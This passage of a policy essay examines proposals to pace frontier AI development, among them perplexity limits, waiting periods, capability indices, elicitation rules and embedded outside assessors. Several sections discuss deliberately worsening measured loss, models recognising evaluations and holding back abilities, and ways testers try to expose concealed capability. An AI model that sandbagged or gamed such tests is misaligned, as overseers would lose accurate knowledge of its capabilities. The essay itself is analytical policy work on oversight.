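They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

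perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each token before seeing it. Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, which is better. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the model's "loss", the number developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

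Like other capability thresholds, a limit on perplexity still applies when a developer finds a cheaper way to train. A model's perplexity is also harder to dispute than whether it counts as a "superhuman researcher", and developers can forecast perplexity before a training run ends.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses OpenAI's own figures, published by Pachocki, for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2 per cent a year and now falls by 14 per cent.

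Some of that change might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The figures may also not allow for a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If another tokenizer had cut the same text into two longer tokens, the perplexity would have been the square root of 256, or 16, though the model predicted the text equally well. A common limit would have to measure uncertainty per character, or something similar, on one dataset that no laboratory had trained on.

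Pachocki named four challenges: laboratories are difficult to compare, perplexity is not connected to any test of what a model can safely do, it leaves out later stages of training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for such comparisons, and they worry more about the later stages of training (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

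### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

The first objection to a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, though o3 was more capable. This objection is hard to answer because the models are OpenAI's own.

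Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse by adjusting the training, without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but may still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a developer might instead train the model to give a one-in-a-million chance to some harmless token that makes up a thousandth of the text. If the model would otherwise have predicted that token easily, its loss rises by ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.014. On OpenAI's scale, that hides more than half a year of progress at the old pace, or about a month at the new one.

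Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspect model to bring out its full capabilities. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could change its perplexity.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. It is uncertain how much companies could improve AI through reinforcement learning without more pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn one of today's pretrained models into a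 superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter models despite the limit.

They support the limit anyway, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because it would slow capabilities somewhat and companies could add other measures later. They are more concerned that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit kept companies from using them at full scale. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Pachocki expects a burst of such discoveries as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

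Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking capability would have caught o3. But all three are harder to measure than loss, so Kaplan's alternative needs good tests even more than Pachocki's does.

### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law under which, for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future frontier models. An expert agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei is trying to draw a line on a spectrum that runs from AI writing code for filtering data, as it has done for years, to AI building its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

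The waiting period is therefore a temporary ban on an activity, and capability only determines which models it covers. Applying it only requires comparing a new model with an older one, which is easier than deciding at what level AI becomes dangerous, but "significantly greater" still needs a number.

If the threshold were five points on some index, a company could release models four points apart and never wait. The rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, but the steps would still be small compared with the error in the scores. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had been rising by about 14 points a year, or 2.3 points in 60 days. Its estimate for a single model can be uncertain by more than 2.3 points in either direction.

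Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that making every improved AI model wait 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same project's model, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. The delay is modest because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this reasoning does not depend on the details of the forecast.

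Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scornful of the promise. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would complete the process, in which case the waits would total at most 84 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also delayed a training run. Lifland puts that delay at six weeks and calculates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though this figure may be slightly too low.

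These figures leave out what people could do with the time. A 60-day wait would let testers examine a model before it did any research, which matters if the threat comes from its use inside the company. But the company would still have to decide which research the wait covered. Better methods for checking a model's reasoning could make it both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure would be tempted to call such work safety research.

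### Measuring the ability to do AI research

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one scale. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, so that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a steepness of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A model two units better scores 88 per cent, and one four units better scores 98 per cent. Above that, the scores barely distinguish models, and harder benchmarks are needed. Epoch fits all the scores together so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

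The index measures general ability, so a model could be unusually good at AI research without a high score. It also has wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could have been confident which side of a 155 threshold it was on. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection, that benchmarks may reliably show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Equal steps on the scale could therefore be small changes in practice or enormous ones.

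METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours means that the model has an even chance at a task that takes a person eight hours, not that it can work for that long. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50 per cent chance of success but only about 25 minutes for 80 per cent, and a company could honestly report either figure.

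*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that longer tasks also tend to need more expertise, so a higher horizon may reflect more knowledge of machine learning rather than more persistence. Mixing the two may be acceptable for a limit on automated research, since a researcher needs both. A more serious problem is that the tasks need clear instructions and a way to check the answer, because choosing the question is a large part of research.

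*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), comes closer to that. It has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming skill do not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

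For a company short of compute, choosing experiments better speeds up progress fairly directly. But the sample is only eight tasks, and a model that excels at small experiments may be worse at judging which results will hold in a training run a thousand times larger. The 2.3 figure is also a ratio of experimental compute, so it does not mean that AI progress would be 2.3 times as fast.

The measures can give different results for the past as well as the future. Epoch found that progress on its index became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, while progress on METR's horizon became 40 per cent faster in October. The choice of models can also affect a trend, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data. A law limiting the rate of progress would need to specify the index and the models.

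Another approach is to measure the laboratory as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures could reveal that a company had automated its research by running thousands of copies of an ordinary model, which no test of a single copy would show. But a company could lower the share of research attributed to AI by having people formally approve the AI's work.

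### Rules for testing

Companies advertise high benchmark scores, so until now they have had a strong incentive to get the best performance from their models. A capability limit would instead reward them for low scores. The missile regime's members had the same incentive to understate range, and in 2002 they agreed to calculate it for the most favourable flight profile. An equivalent rule for AI would require the highest score that anyone could get from the model. This is much harder to establish, because a missile's maximum range can be calculated by assuming a full fuel tank, and there is no similar way to calculate an AI model's maximum score.

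Part of this is elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do. The tester may need to switch off the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, try many prompts, or train it briefly on similar problems. A 2024 commentary on an Anthropic release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted that the British government's testers seemed to have had only shallow access to the model. Users would have more time and newer, better techniques, so they might eventually find abilities the testers had missed.

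A threshold also has to specify the computing budget, because many models do better when they can use more of it. For example, a model might score 40 per cent on a test with $10 of computing per problem and 55 per cent with $1,000, so whether it crosses a 50 per cent threshold would depend on the budget. Google DeepMind's automation threshold sensibly requires the AI to do the work for about what the human team costs. That budget would be too small for a weapon or a cyberattack, where one success may be worth millions.

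Tools can matter as much as thinking time. A model that can browse the web, run code and delegate to copies of itself may complete a project that it could not complete without those tools. A test for automated research should use the same software the company gives its own researchers, which outside testers may not have.

A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds one time in ten, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and in fifty tries it is over 99 per cent. Repeated attempts help in research, where the best result counts as long as somebody can recognise it, but not in a theft where the first failure sets off an alarm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs to see about 300 failures in a row.

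A capability threshold does not work if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This shows that a model can often tell when people are examining it, but not that the model hid any ability, because the evaluation tested behaviour. Testers can look for unexplained gaps, such as failing easy problems after solving hard ones. They can also train the model on the task with a reward for correct answers, which should bring out any ability it is concealing. Neither method is certain to work on a model that understands what the testers are looking for.

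### Who measures, and who grants exceptions

Under most of the 2026 proposals, companies would still do much of the measuring. The critique of OpenAI's red line found that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking dangers and for deliberate underperformance, but none had tested its capacity for self-improvement. Companies have the strongest reason to be lenient about this capability, because they benefit from using a model for research long before they sell it.

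In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, an outside organisation, access similar to that of employees. Their first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions affected its findings. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

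OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. With four assessors, a problem is less likely to be missed by all of them. But under both companies' arrangements, an assessor who thinks a model has crossed a threshold can only report it, and outsiders may be unable to check the reasoning.

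Amodei wants a law to require embedded assessors at every frontier company and to let the government block any release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. OpenAI also favours national rules based on capability. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, concedes that laboratories currently "largely set their own rules" and asks for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

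No proposal has settled who could allow a company to exceed a limit. Altman and Brockman would allow it once the company had shown adequate safeguards, but they do not say who would judge them. Amodei's plan would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, but his description does not mention shortening it, for example when a company needs its newest model to fix a security flaw. At OpenAI, a group of the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the decision publicly. If every company had the same option, one careless release could lead to looser limits for all of them.
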